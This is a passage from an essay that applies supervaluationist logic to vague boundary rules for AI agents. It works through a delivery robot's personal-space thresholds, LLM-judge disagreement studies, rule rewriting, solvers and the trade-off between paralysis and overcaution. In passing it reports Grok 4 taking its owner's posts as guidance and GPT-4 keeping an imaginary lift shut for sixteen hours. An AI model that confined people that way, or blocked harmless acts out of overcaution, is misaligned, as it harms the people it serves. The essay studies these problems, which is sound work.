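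A ruling on a borderline case removes every sharpening that disagrees with it. Suppose a court rules that the robot intruded on the man at the bus stop by parking 1.1 metres from him for ten minutes. Of the four sharpenings, only (1.2, 5) agrees, so it alone now decides every other case on the pavement. The other three counted it as an intrusion when a robot stopped 30 centimetres from a child's face for four seconds, but (1.2, 5) allows five seconds at any distance. The ruling that protected the man therefore makes it super-permitted for the robot to stop that close to the child.

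Part of the fault lies in the list, which had no sharpening that combined a wide zone for long stays with a narrow zone for short ones. Under such a sharpening, a robot would intrude by spending more than five seconds within 1.2 metres or more than one second within half a metre. A court that noticed the effect on the child would have good reason to reopen the list. If it did not notice, later courts would inherit the result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the general problem interpretive lock-in and describe how judges guard against it. Some judges rule only on the dispute before them and avoid broad theory. Courts can also postpone a question, for example by holding that a case came too early. These habits slow the deletion of sharpenings, but every ruling on a borderline case still deletes some.

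Courts also rule only after the robot has parked, and only if somebody sues, which few people would do over a robot that stood too close. An agent that must decide within seconds can use existing rulings but cannot obtain a new one.

### A panel of interpreters

A panel can meet in advance and need not have a stake in the outcome. The framework that He and colleagues propose is the nearest thing to a working set of admissible readings. An interpreter in their sense takes a scenario s, a set of rules C and a strategy T for reading rules, and returns a judgment such as "complies" or "does not comply". A strategy is reasonable if it and the reading it produces meet three criteria:

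- Relevance: the reading relies on the text of the rules.
- Groundedness: the way the strategy applies the rules has logical support, whether legal or practical.
- Consistency: the reasoning that leads to a judgment is coherent and free of contradictions.

These criteria test an interpreter's reasoning rather than the resulting classifications, which Fine's constraints test. A very literal reading could meet all three criteria and still misclassify a clear case, so a list of sharpenings compiled this way would also need to be checked against the clear cases.

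To measure disagreement, He and colleagues take the share P(y) of the reasonable interpreters who return each judgment y about a scenario and compute the Shannon entropy of those shares:

D(s) = − Σ P(y) log P(y), summed over the possible judgments y

With two possible judgments and logarithms to base 2, D runs from 0 to 1. On a panel of five, it is 0 if all agree, about 0.72 if one dissents and about 0.97 if two do. So D is 0 when an action is super-permitted or super-forbidden on the panel's readings, and above 0 when it is indeterminate. D does not distinguish super-permitted from super-forbidden, and it has the same value whether a panel splits four to one for an action or against it.

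He and colleagues simulated the panel with five open models released in 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for its model Claude, rewriting each instruction for choosing between two answers as a requirement that begins "Your response must". The scenarios came from WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, from which they randomly drew 5,000 English conversations of medium length. The models judged, yes or no, whether the reply in each conversation complied with a given rule. The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations, then tested the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

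For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. The most disputed rule, that replies must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, split the judges in 94% of scenarios, and the next, which required a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", split them in 86%. The rules on opposing torture (24%) and respecting freedom of thought (21%) were among the least disputed.

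He and colleagues then told all five judge models to read the rules in the same way. They wrote 12 strategies based on *Reading Law* (2012), a manual by the judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. One strategy is to read the words narrowly, and another is to follow the rule's purpose. The other ten adapt particular canons, such as treating a list as complete or assuming that every word adds something. A shared strategy usually reduced disagreement. On the equality rule, average entropy fell from 0.81 with no strategy to 0.55 when the models treated lists as complete. But the effect varied by rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 strategies removed more disagreement than it introduced. With no strategy, all five models leaned towards broad readings overall, so a designer who doesn't choose a strategy still gets a particular way of reading.

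Restricting the set of strategies can raise entropy, although the paper also claims that it cannot, since fewer readings remain to draw from. If three readings permit an action and one forbids it, D is about 0.81, and deleting two of the permissive readings raises it to 1. An exploratory analysis in the paper's appendix is consistent with this, since adding strategies after the fourth often lowered entropy. The three verdicts do not have this problem, because deleting a reading never makes a settled verdict indeterminate. Counting indeterminate cases is therefore a better way to tell whether the set has become more decisive than averaging D.

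### Vagueness, error and the panel's disagreements

Unless every member of a panel reads a rule competently, their disagreement doesn't show that the rule is vague. These judges were open models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so some of their disagreement may be error.

The appendix to He and colleagues' paper gives a reason to suspect that something other than vagueness contributes to the models' disagreement. The researchers also had a single model, Qwen2.5, judge under each of the 12 strategies. The equality rule, which split the five models in 94% of scenarios, was among the five rules on which Qwen2.5's verdicts varied least. The rules on torture and freedom of thought, on which the five models agreed most often, were among the five on which its verdicts varied most. If both comparisons measured how vague a rule's wording is, they should rank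 the rules roughly similarly, but for these rules the rankings are nearly reversed.

Part of the explanation may be that some conversations have nothing to do with the rule. He et al. point out that Constitutional AI has no explicit check on whether a rule applies to a situation. If a user asks for a soup recipe, one judge may fail the reply because it doesn't recognise a right to equality, and another may pass it because nothing in it is unfair. Their disagreement would come from a gap in the rule, not from a borderline case of equality.

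Gur-Arieh et al. interpret the same results differently. They argue that He et al. treat disagreement as noise to remove, when it is a sign that the rule leaves open a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. They would be more worried if all the models had agreed, because that would create the illusion of a single correct reading. This is a good argument against making consensus the goal, but it assumes that the models' judgments were defensible, which needs to be tested separately.

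At Reddit, O'Herlihy and Català studied cases where a moderation model and human moderators had reached different decisions. They used an auditing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to check whether the moderation model's decision followed from the written rules. Their sample, which was weighted towards contested posts, contained 6,760 such disagreements. The audit found no support in the rules for the moderation model's decision in 19.4% of them and counted the other 80.6% as defensible. On 30 cases that 121 people also rated, the auditor's defensibility signal correlated with their ratings at 0.66. If the split between defensible and unsupported decisions holds elsewhere, most disagreement about a written rule arises because the rule is open to more than one reading, and a substantial minority comes from mistakes. But the auditor is itself a language model, and human moderators apply unwritten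 norms that it has no access to.

A panel can also agree on a wrong answer. Rhodes had four models classify conditions in rules by whether a fixed procedure could settle them or somebody had to use judgment. When all four chose the fixed procedure, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% of the time on the rules of a working AI agent, because there they tended to err in the same direction. If the only reading that forbids an action is one that no panellist considered, the panel will wrongly call the action super-permitted. Choosing panellists who differ helps, and so does letting outsiders propose readings.

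### Rewriting the rule until the panel agrees

He and colleagues also tried changing the rule instead of the panel. They compare this to the work of a government agency that turns a vague statute into regulations. The interpreters were the single model Qwen2.5 under its 12 strategies, and the rules were the five that gave it the most varied verdicts. A smaller model proposed new wordings by one of two methods. In the first it saw three hard scenarios and wrote ten revisions a round, and the program kept whichever produced the least disagreement. The other method was reinforcement learning, with a reward that counted agreement among the interpreters four times as heavily as closeness to the original wording. Average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations fell sharply:

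| Subject of the rule | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, independence and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people then judged whether the revisions kept the original meaning. Each revision in the table passed with a majority. The first method produced passing wordings for only one of the five rules. It turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand for an original "song or rhyme" that promotes good behaviour.

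Even the successful revisions changed what the rules required as well as making them less vague. "Discourage and oppose torture" became "not promote or condone" it. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so its status under the original rule was unclear, but it certainly doesn't condone torture, so it passes the new rule. (The paper's discussion of this example swaps the two versions.) The rule on privacy and property, which is close to being a boundary rule, changed from "respect" to "not infringe upon". Both revisions replaced a duty to do something with a duty to refrain, which removes a whole class of doubtful cases and also part of what the rule demanded. No reading of the old torture rule could make this change and keep the rule's clear cases, since a reply that ignored a user's plea for help against a torturer might well break the old rule and pass the new one.

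He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a rewritten rule matches its author's intent. They also measured the improvement with the same judge that had guided the rewriting, and they did not test the new rules on the panel of five models. Still, the method could help an author who sees the candidate rules and takes responsibility for choosing one. One revision of the privacy rule restricted it to disclosures made "unreasonably and without consent", and the human readers on balance thought that this changed the meaning. An author might prefer the revision anyway, but choosing it would mean changing the rule.

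### Whether more detail narrows the disputed zone

Authors can also keep the rule and add explanation, examples and exceptions. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect, with different results.

The moderators of r/AskReddit, one of Reddit's largest communities, have been refining their rules for over a decade. O'Herlihy and Català had one auditing model check 37,286 of the community's decisions against three versions of these rules. They measured ambiguity as the share of decisions for which the auditor found that the rules also supported the opposite decision. This share was 18.2% with the rules' headings alone, 8.8% with short descriptions and examples added, and 7.4% with the full text, including exceptions and worked cases. Most of the change came in decisions to remove a post, where the share fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. The share of decisions that the auditor considered defensible barely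 changed, from 97.4% to 98.1%.

Adding detail shrank the disputed zone, and the shorter descriptions accounted for most of the reduction. But the conditions were favourable, because the people who wrote the detail had authority over the rules and years of actual disputes to learn from, so their text resembles a body of precedent. Even with everything written down, roughly 2,800 decisions could still have gone either way. The figures also reflect one model's judgment of how open the rules were, and a different auditor might judge differently.

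Rhodes's study, a preprint by a single author at a company, tested a narrower task. Four models sorted conditions into those that a fixed check can settle, such as keeping logs for 24 months, and those that need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is "adequate". Rhodes left the conditions unchanged and lengthened the sorting instructions instead, adding a four-step procedure, five rules for doubtful cases and eight worked examples. The share of conditions on which the models were not unanimous fell from 65% to 34% for the EU's AI Act and from 52% to 32% for guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers. For 73 conditions from a credit agent's operating rules, the share stayed at 33% because 12 conditions became disputed and 12 others ceased to be.

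Agreement did not make the models accurate either. Among the 71 regulatory conditions on which the longer instructions produced unanimity, the models were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% where they had agreed without help. Answering "a fixed check will do" every time would have scored 74.6%. Rhodes then replaced only the eight worked examples in the instructions with eight equally correct ones. About a third of the conditions that the instructions settled were now different ones, and accuracy on them was 75.9%. These percentages are approximate because a language model supplied the answers that counted as right on regulatory text. The change in which conditions were settled is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on an answer key.

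Rhodes's models sorted conditions rather than judging whether actions broke them, so the result does not contradict Reddit's. It does suggest caution about using worked examples to fix the set of sharpenings. A company that gives its robot eight examples of intrusion rules out some sharpenings, and a different eight could have ruled out others, perhaps without anyone intending either outcome. When examples determine which sharpenings remain, the company should publish them as part of the rule so that people can object to the choice.

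### When a model settles on one reading

All the candidates so far would know that they were choosing, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that the choice can go unnoticed. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a large language model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns just one, bypassing the ways in which people normally argue about meaning. Their use of "ambiguity" includes vagueness. In 2023 an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case under such a rule, but a yes or no from the model conceals this, and the district may never learn that there was a choice to make.

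The model applies one sharpening, but its answer looks like a verdict on all of them. A user told that an action is forbidden cannot tell whether it is super-forbidden or forbidden only on the reading the model happened to use. People do this to each other too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more about models: the same tendency reaches a huge number of users, people are inclined to treat a fluent answer as final, and nobody can appeal against it. Training adds to the problem by rewarding confident answers over hedged ones. Sometimes the reading can be traced to one person. Reporters found that xAI's Grok 4, when asked about divisive political topics, sometimes searched for posts by the company's owner, Elon Musk, and used his views as guidance.

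A safeguard proposed in a talk by Dave Wilner gives the model several paraphrases of the same policy. If its verdicts differ, the system flags the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. This would catch a model that wavers between readings, but not one that has settled firmly on a single reading. Rhodes ran into this problem when drawing answers five times from records of an agent's actions. Agreement among the five attempts was no better than chance at separating conditions that a fixed check could settle from those that needed judgment. Whether an agent had given advice about restructuring a debt is a matter of judgment, for example, but the model gave the same answer every time.

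Asking the model for a list of readings avoids relying on its hesitation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest interfaces that show several interpretations side by side, with brief reasons and the points where they differ. For a boundary rule, the agent could report each verdict with the sharpenings behind it. Instead of "permitted", the robot at the bus stop would return "permitted on (0.5, 1), (0.8, 1) and (1.0, 3), forbidden on (1.2, 5)". People could then see whether a sharpening was missing, and no one could delete (1.2, 5) without others being able to see the change.

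## Computing the verdict for an action

To compute a verdict, one describes the action exactly, applies every sharpening to that description and checks whether the answers agree. For the delivery robot, the description is a distance and a time. The table gives verdicts for four actions, first under the original 12 sharpenings and then under the four that remained once wider radii had to be paired with longer allowances. In each case the robot stays at the stated distance from the person for the full stated time, and the person has not consented.

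| Action | Intrudes, of 12 | Verdict on the 12 | Intrudes, of 4 | Verdict on the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing at 1.5 m | 0 | super-permitted | 0 | super-permitted |
| Standing at 0.3 m for 10 s | 12 | super-forbidden | 4 | super-forbidden |
| Passing at 0.9 m for 2 s | 2 | indeterminate | 0 | super-permitted |
| Being at 0.6 m for 4 s | 6 | indeterminate | 2 | indeterminate |

At 0.9 metres the robot is inside the two widest radii, but two seconds exceeds only the one-second allowance, so it intrudes only under the sharpenings (1.0, 1) and (1.2, 1). Neither is on the shorter list, so the pass becomes super-permitted. At 0.6 metres the robot is inside three radii, and four seconds exceeds two of the allowances, so it intrudes under 3 × 2 = 6 sharpenings. Two of these, (0.8, 1) and (1.0, 3), are on the shorter list, so the verdict stays indeterminate.

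A moving robot's distance from a person changes, so let L(d) be the longest unbroken time during an encounter that the robot spends closer than d metres. The robot intrudes on (d, t) exactly when L(d) > t, so it needs to record only one number for each radius. Suppose it steers round a man with a pushchair, and L(0.5) = 0, L(0.8) = 0.9, L(1.0) = 3.5 and L(1.2) = 6 seconds. It then intrudes on five of the 12 sharpenings and on two of the four.

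All this assumes that the robot knows the distances. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, separates doubt about the facts from doubt about where to draw a line. His example is a robot that tastes coffee with an imperfect sugar sensor. A state of the world has an objective part, the number of grains in the cup, and a subjective part for each agent, which includes its sensor reading and can include its cut-off for "sweet". Halpern defines an agent as reporting that the coffee is sweet if it is sweet in every plausible state that shares the agent's current subjective part. According to that agent, the coffee is definitely sweet if it is sweet in every state with the same objective part.

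Like the "definitely" calculation, the boundary test fixes the facts and varies the line. Suppose the delivery robot waits ten seconds beside someone and measures the gap as 1.25 metres, with an error of up to 0.1 metres. If the true gap is under 1.2 metres, waiting there is forbidden on the sharpening (1.2, 5) and therefore indeterminate. Otherwise it is super-permitted. This measurement doesn't settle which verdict is correct, but a more accurate sensor would.

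### Shortcuts

If only one threshold is open, checking two sharpenings is enough. For example, if the allowance is fixed at one second and the radius can be any number from 0.5 to 1.2 metres, there are infinitely many sharpenings. But an action permitted at 1.2 metres is permitted at every smaller radius, and one forbidden at 0.5 metres is forbidden at every larger radius. Any other action is indeterminate.

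This works because the sharpenings can be put in order. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, treat sharpenings somewhat like committee members whose judgments have to be combined, and they define the condition exactly. There must be one ordering in which, for every sentence, the sharpenings that make it true all lie on one side of those that don't. They think a single vague predicate may meet this condition, but see no reason to expect it when several are involved.

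The robot's rule fails the condition even though it has only one predicate, because "intrude" has two thresholds. On the shorter list, being at 0.6 metres for two seconds is forbidden only under (0.8, 1), being at 0.9 metres for four seconds only under (1.0, 3), and parking at 1.1 metres for ten minutes only under (1.2, 5). To meet the condition, all three of these sharpenings would have to be at ends of the line, which is impossible because a line has only two ends.

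With several thresholds, it is sometimes enough to check the corners, the sharpenings at which every parameter takes its highest or lowest value. This works if moving any one parameter, with the others held fixed, can change the verdict at most once. From any sharpening that forbids an action, one can then move each parameter in turn to one of its ends without making the action permitted, and so reach a corner that forbids it. The same holds for permission, so if all the corners agree, every sharpening between them agrees too. Ten parameters have 1,024 corners, however many values lie between the ends. If it is also known which direction makes each parameter stricter, the strictest and most lenient corners are enough, as they were for the robot's original 12 sharpenings.

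Some parameters break the first requirement. Suppose a designer replaces the clock with an average, so that the robot intrudes if its mean gap over the last w seconds of an encounter is under 1 metre. The robot spends five seconds at 5 metres, four at 0.3 metres and a final second at 2 metres. The mean is 2 metres for w = 1 and 2.82 metres for w = 10, so the encounter is permitted at both extremes. But for w = 5 the mean is 0.64 metres, which is an intrusion that checking only the extremes would miss.

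The corners must also be admissible. Of the original grid's four corners, only (0.5, 1) and (1.2, 5) are on the shorter list, and both permit the robot to be at 0.6 metres for four seconds. Checking only those two would give "super-permitted", even though the two intermediate sharpenings forbid the action.

Although the corner (1.2, 1) is inadmissible, it is stricter than every sharpening on the shorter list, so any action permitted on it is super-permitted and needs no further checking. An action forbidden on it may or may not be super-permitted. The pass at 0.9 metres, for example, is forbidden on (1.2, 1) but super-permitted on the shorter list.

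Skipping sharpenings that others make redundant also saves work. The sharpening (0.8, 1) forbids everything that (0.5, 1) forbids, so a test of whether an action is super-permitted can skip (0.5, 1), and a test of whether it is super-forbidden can skip (0.8, 1). Only the full three-way verdict requires all four sharpenings.

### Sampling

When a list of sharpenings is too long to check in full and has no usable corners, a designer may draw sharpenings at random. If a share p of them forbids an action, the probability that none of n independent draws forbids it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is 0.0485. So if all 59 sharpenings drawn permit the action, the designer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the sharpenings on the list forbid it. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 draws, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

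Sampling some of the admissible sharpenings cannot establish that an action is super-permitted. If one sharpening out of 1,024 forbids the action, 59 random draws will miss that sharpening about 94% of the time. Sampling can show that an action is indeterminate, because one draw that permits it and another that forbids it are enough, regardless of the other sharpenings.

The 5% also depends on the method of drawing sharpenings. Suppose the radius can be anything from 0.5 to 1.2 metres, and only radii above 1.17 metres would make some action an intrusion. If every radius is equally likely, those radii make up 4.3% of the draws. If the designer instead makes every area of personal space equally likely, they make up 6.0%. The meaning of "intrude" doesn't favour either method. A designer with little time would do better to look for objections among the strictest settings than to rely on such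 a percentage.

### Whole claims before verdicts

So far each action has raised one question on each sharpening, but many claims about boundaries have parts. One has to evaluate the whole claim on each sharpening before checking whether the results agree, because combining verdicts on the parts can lose information.

A hedge stands between Ruth's and Omar's gardens. The deeds put the boundary "by the hedge", and nothing else settles which side of the hedge it runs on. Nobody else owns land there, so every admissible sharpening puts the hedge in one garden or the other. A gardening robot is considering whether to cut the hedge down, and neither owner has agreed to its removal.

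| | Cutting crosses Ruth's boundary | Cutting crosses Omar's boundary | Cutting crosses somebody's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening 1: hedge in Ruth's garden | true | false | true |
| Sharpening 2: hedge in Omar's garden | false | true | true |
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | true |
| Strong Kleene logic | neither | neither | neither |

Cutting down the hedge is super-forbidden (forbidden on every admissible sharpening), even though it is indeterminate whose hedge it is. This includes any sharpening that runs the line through the middle of the hedge, since the robot would then be crossing both owners' boundaries.

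Strong Kleene logic, which has three truth values, works in the opposite order. In the version that List and colleagues describe, a simple sentence is true or false if all sharpenings agree on it and "neither" if they don't. Fixed rules then determine the values of compound sentences. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise "neither". For the hedge, both parts are "neither", so the compound is too, and the logic gives no verdict. A robot that refused only actions that came out as forbidden would cut the hedge down.

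Strong Kleene logic sometimes answers "neither" when supervaluationism calls a compound true or false. But when it calls a compound made with "and", "or" and "not" true or false, supervaluationism gives the same answer. If "A or B" is true in Strong Kleene logic, for instance, one of its parts is true on every sharpening, so the compound is too. Because the logic needs only one value for each simple sentence, an agent could use it as a quick first pass and go through the sharpenings when the answer is "neither".

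Consent can change the verdict on removing the hedge without settling who owns it. If only Ruth agrees, the removal is permitted on the sharpening that gives her the hedge and forbidden on the other, so whether it is permitted is indeterminate. If both agree, the removal is super-permitted, although it remains indeterminate whose agreement was necessary.

An agent can make the same mistake by judging the steps of a plan one at a time. Suppose Ruth has agreed to trimming but not spraying, and Omar to spraying but not trimming. Trimming is permitted if the hedge is Ruth's and forbidden if it is Omar's, while spraying is the reverse, so each act alone is indeterminate. Doing both is super-forbidden, because on either sharpening one of the acts lacks the owner's consent. A robot that checks each act separately and blocks only super-forbidden ones would trim on Monday and spray on Tuesday. It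 would certainly have broken the rule, although nobody could say on which day. The strict requirement avoids this by blocking each act, but any laxer policy has to check the whole plan.

### The complaint about compositionality

Logicians usually expect truth to be compositional, meaning that the truth values of a sentence's parts determine the truth value of the whole. Supervaluationism breaks this principle, as Fine's example of a blob on the border between pink and red shows. Similarly, "the hedge is Ruth's or Omar's" is true although neither part is true. List and colleagues cite Michael Tye and Ellie Ripley among those who object to the theory for this reason. One might doubt that "the king is bald or not bald" is true if neither half is true.

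The philosopher Jamie Tappenden calls the ordinary version of the complaint the objection from upper-case letters. As Varzi explains it, the critic hears that "either A or B" is true and insists, banging the table, that EITHER A OR B must be true. Varzi replies bluntly that supervaluationists have to accept this feature of their theory or leave it.

Truth is fully compositional on any single sharpening. Compositionality fails when each part of a sentence is reduced to one of three labels before the parts are combined. An agent should instead store the set of sharpenings on which each part is true, since these sets determine the set for the whole sentence, and work out labels only at the end. For example, "cutting crosses Ruth's boundary" has the set {1}, and "cutting crosses Omar's boundary" has {2}. The set for an "or" sentence is the union of the sets of its parts, here {1, 2}, which contains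 every sharpening. The set for an "and" sentence is the intersection of the sets of its parts, and the set for a "not" sentence contains every sharpening on which the negated sentence is not true.

A theorem in List and colleagues' paper shows what one gives up by insisting on compositional labels. They set five conditions on any method of getting from the verdicts of the sharpenings to an overall verdict:

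- It gives a result whatever combination of verdicts the sharpenings return.
- Anything that follows logically from overall truths is itself an overall truth.
- If the sharpenings agree about every sentence, their shared view is the result.
- The overall status of a sentence depends only on how the sharpenings judge that sentence.
- Every sharpening can make a difference in some circumstances.

Supervaluationism is the only method that meets all five conditions. Strong Kleene logic fails the fourth because it can fail to count a compound sentence as true even when every sharpening makes it true. Someone who considers compositionality essential will reject the fourth condition, and the theorem can't settle that disagreement. But the condition seems right to me for a boundary rule, because if an act breaks the rule wherever the line falls, uncertainty about the parts of the sentence is no reason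 to withhold the verdict.

Donnelly (2025), in *Vagueness without truth functionality?*, defends supervaluationism against Smith's argument that any adequate model of truth must make the truth value of a compound sentence depend on the values of its parts. Donnelly rejects that requirement but argues that standard versions of the theory lack the structure to work out, by a fixed procedure, how a sentence's subject matter bears on its truth. He thinks newer versions supply this structure with conceptual spaces, a framework from cognitive science that treats concepts as regions in a space of qualities. The robot's distances and times resemble a very small space of this kind, in which each sharpening marks off the region of intrusions. The hedge needs an explicit statement that no land lies between the gardens, because otherwise a sharpening could leave the hedge without an owner.

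The critics are right that the compound verdict leaves something out. It is enough to rule out cutting, but if the robot cuts anyway, the verdict does not determine whether Ruth or Omar is owed a new hedge.

### Using a solver

*XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for Italian criminal law that handles vague terms much as the test does. The program uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver returns "answer sets", which are collections of facts that satisfy the rules and contain only facts the rules support. A program may have no answer sets, one or many, and a "choice rule" lets the solver choose among alternatives.

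In Italian law, how closely a stolen object adhered to the victim's body helps determine whether a theft was snatch theft or robbery. No objective measure of adherence exists, so Dovier and colleagues wrote a choice rule that assigns it one of several levels. The solver returns one answer set for each level, with its consequences. The researchers suggest that a judge could use cautious reasoning, accepting a conclusion that holds in all the answer sets. Under brave reasoning, a conclusion that holds in only one or a few might be accepted temporarily and analyzed further.

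Cautious reasoning corresponds to asking what holds on every sharpening. For the pavement, a choice rule could pick one radius and one allowance, which gives 12 answer sets, and a constraint against mismatched pairs would leave four. Another rule would derive an intrusion whenever the robot was inside the radius for longer than the allowance. To test whether an action is super-permitted, one adds a constraint that keeps only the answer sets with an intrusion. If none remain, no sharpening forbids the action. A choice rule would assign the hedge to Ruth or Omar, and both answer sets would contain a crossing.

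A complete search of this kind proves its result, unlike 59 random draws. It can still be slow, because deciding whether a program has an answer set is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. Before the extra constraint is added, the solver must also find at least one answer set. If the rules contradict each other, no answer set exists and every action would pass as super-permitted.

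Dovier and colleagues test for such faults with past criminal cases. They give the solver the facts of a case, and if it finds no answer set, they treat the rules as too restrictive and add exceptions. They then check whether the program reaches the expected outcome. This is close to checking a list of sharpenings against the clear cases. The program's conclusions can also be explained with software tools. Over 30 test cases, one tool took an average of 0.078 seconds to write out a chain of reasons, and another took 1.65 seconds to draw a graph.

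The program handles disagreement between courts differently from the boundary test. In 2008 Italy's highest court treated neck pain as an illness, which matters for the crime of personal injury, but in 2022 a court in Bari called it mere pain. One principle of interpretation favours the higher court and another favours the later ruling. The program keeps both classifications in a single answer set and marks a contradiction. A supervaluationist would instead give each ruling its own answer set, provided both were admissible readings of "illness", and the charge of personal injury would then be indeterminate.

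Adherence is also partly a matter of fact. A photograph can show how tightly a bag was held, but not how tight is enough. Dovier and colleagues let new evidence remove levels from the choice, which suits the facts but not the vague standard. A program for the boundary test would need separate choice rules for the facts and the standard, so that evidence could narrow the possible facts without deleting a sharpening.

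The encoding can also be wrong. Dovier and colleagues wrote theirs by hand because ChatGPT, when asked to encode an object's adherence to the body, encoded the thief's control over the object instead. But their own example appears to contain a mistake. The program assigns level 4 to earrings locked to the earlobes, which implies that higher levels mean tighter adherence. Yet for a photograph that shows a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist, the sample constraint removes the levels below 2, which would be the loose ones.

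## When few actions, or none, pass on every sharpening

The strict requirement that an agent take only super-permitted actions is of little use if almost no actions qualify. Critics who raise this problem may mean that the agent is paralysed, because none of its options is super-permitted, or that it is overcautious, because it has a super-permitted option but gives up harmless acts to stay within the requirement. Anyone who has the list of sharpenings and a description of the situation can check for paralysis. Overcaution is harder to establish, because someone has to judge that the forgone acts were harmless.

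Advocates of boundary rules for AI systems saw this danger. Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis, as quoted in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, requires that people very likely survive if boundary violations stay near zero, and that bringing violations to zero be feasible with high probability using accessible technology. Widening a boundary makes the first condition more plausible and the second less so. The compilation also quotes an explanation of davidad's plan that accepts that a system that only preserves boundaries probably could not be used to stop people dying of cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary, although it could help against violence and pandemics.

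### Long lists

An extra sharpening can remove acts from the super-permitted set but never add any. Suppose that each sharpening independently permits a certain harmless act with probability 0.99. The probability that the act passes every sharpening is then 0.89 with 12 sharpenings, 0.37 with 100 and 0.05 with 300. On this model, a designer who added every sharpening that anyone proposed would end up with a robot that did almost nothing, even though each sharpening was lenient by itself.

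Real sharpenings are not independent, because they answer the same few questions. If only the radius of personal space is open, an act that passes at the widest radius passes at all the others. So if the widest of 300 radii permits 99% of harmless acts, the whole list does too. With three independent open questions, each with a strictest answer that permits 99% of harmless acts, about 97% pass on every sharpening, however many values each question has. Adding an independent question therefore rules out more harmless acts than adding a hundred values between the existing extremes of an old one.

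Even fewer harmless acts pass when the sharpenings overlap less in what they forbid than independent ones would. If 100 sharpenings each forbid a different 1% of harmless acts, no harmless act passes them all. A list compiled from people with very different sensitivities could come closer to this than a list of radii, since one person minds smells, another noise and a third being looked at.

The requirement also blocks plans more often than single acts. If a delivery involves 50 encounters and the robot has an independent 0.99 chance of finding a super-permitted way through each, it has a 0.61 chance of completing the delivery.

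### A threshold of zero

A single strict sharpening can forbid everything an agent does around other people. Critch's infiltration formula needs a threshold for how many bits of influence count as a crossing, and a designer could set it at zero. But the carbon dioxide in one person's breath enters another's blood, and body heat warms the skin of anyone nearby, so everything a person does in company has some influence by a route other than perception. A threshold of zero therefore forbids all of these acts, and none of them can be super-permitted, however many other sharpenings allow them.

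A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, a post that proposes to define an agent's safety as the preservation of its boundary, presented this as a dilemma. Under a narrow definition, it is easy to describe ways to torture or destroy the agent without crossing its boundary. Under a definition wide enough to rule these out, such as "my membrane is my entire state", people would cross each other's boundaries "all the time". They would have to presume consent constantly, and that presumption, rather than the boundary, would determine what is permitted. The commenter concluded that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. Another reader objected that the commenter had asserted this about all definitions without showing it for any.

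The threshold of zero is inadmissible, because a sharpening must classify the clear cases correctly. Two friends talking across a table are clearly not violating each other's boundaries, but a threshold of zero would count their conversation as a violation. On Davidad's account, the friends also commit no violation, because ordinary speech pierces no boundary. His account also permits an offer of food that stays within what he calls "operating conditions". Neither reply proves that a boundary rule can guarantee safety, but both remove this cause of paralysis.

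### The corridor

Even a list of sensible sharpenings can leave an agent with no permitted action. Suppose the delivery robot turns a blind corner in a block of flats and finds a woman 0.9 metres away, looking for her keys. A door has locked behind it, so it cannot go back. It can drive past her, spending two seconds at 0.4 metres, or wait where it is for ten seconds until she has gone inside. We can treat each option as time spent at a constant distance and apply the four sharpenings that remained after wider radii were paired with longer allowances.

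| Sharpening | Driving past (0.4 m, 2 s) | Waiting (0.9 m, 10 s) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | forbidden | permitted |
| (0.8, 1) | forbidden | permitted |
| (1.0, 3) | permitted | forbidden |
| (1.2, 5) | permitted | forbidden |

On every sharpening one of the options is permitted, so it is supertrue that the robot has a permitted option. Yet neither option is super-permitted. Similarly, a non-constructive proof in mathematics establishes that something exists without producing an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes epistemicists appealing to such proofs when they say that there is a youngest old man whom nobody can find. Unlike a mathematician with such a proof, the robot still has to choose one of the options.

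Doing nothing is therefore not automatically safe, because a rule about how long one may stay near a person also applies to a stationary robot. Inaction can also confine people, as in the case of the imaginary lift that GPT-4 kept shut for sixteen hours. Davidad holds that failing to provide a benefit, such as a cure one happens to have, is never a boundary violation, but this does not settle whether an agent can violate a boundary by staying where it is.

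If the robot waits four seconds and then drives past, it spends two seconds within half a metre of the woman and six seconds within a metre. That exceeds the allowance on all four sharpenings, so the sequence is super-forbidden, whereas driving past at once would have been indeterminate.

Whether the robot can face a real dilemma depends on which list of sharpenings the designer started with. On the original 12, (1.0, 1) and (1.2, 1) forbid both options, so anyone who accepts either sharpening has to say that the robot will intrude whatever it does. None of the four linked sharpenings creates a dilemma, and they differ only in which option they permit.

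The robot could have avoided being trapped in the corridor by planning ahead. Three metres before the corner, it could have stopped, which is super-permitted, and sent a sound ahead. An agent that looks far enough ahead will rarely be trapped, but it has to treat every blind corner as a possible trap. A robot that refuses to enter corridors for this reason avoids occasional paralysis by being overcautious all the time.

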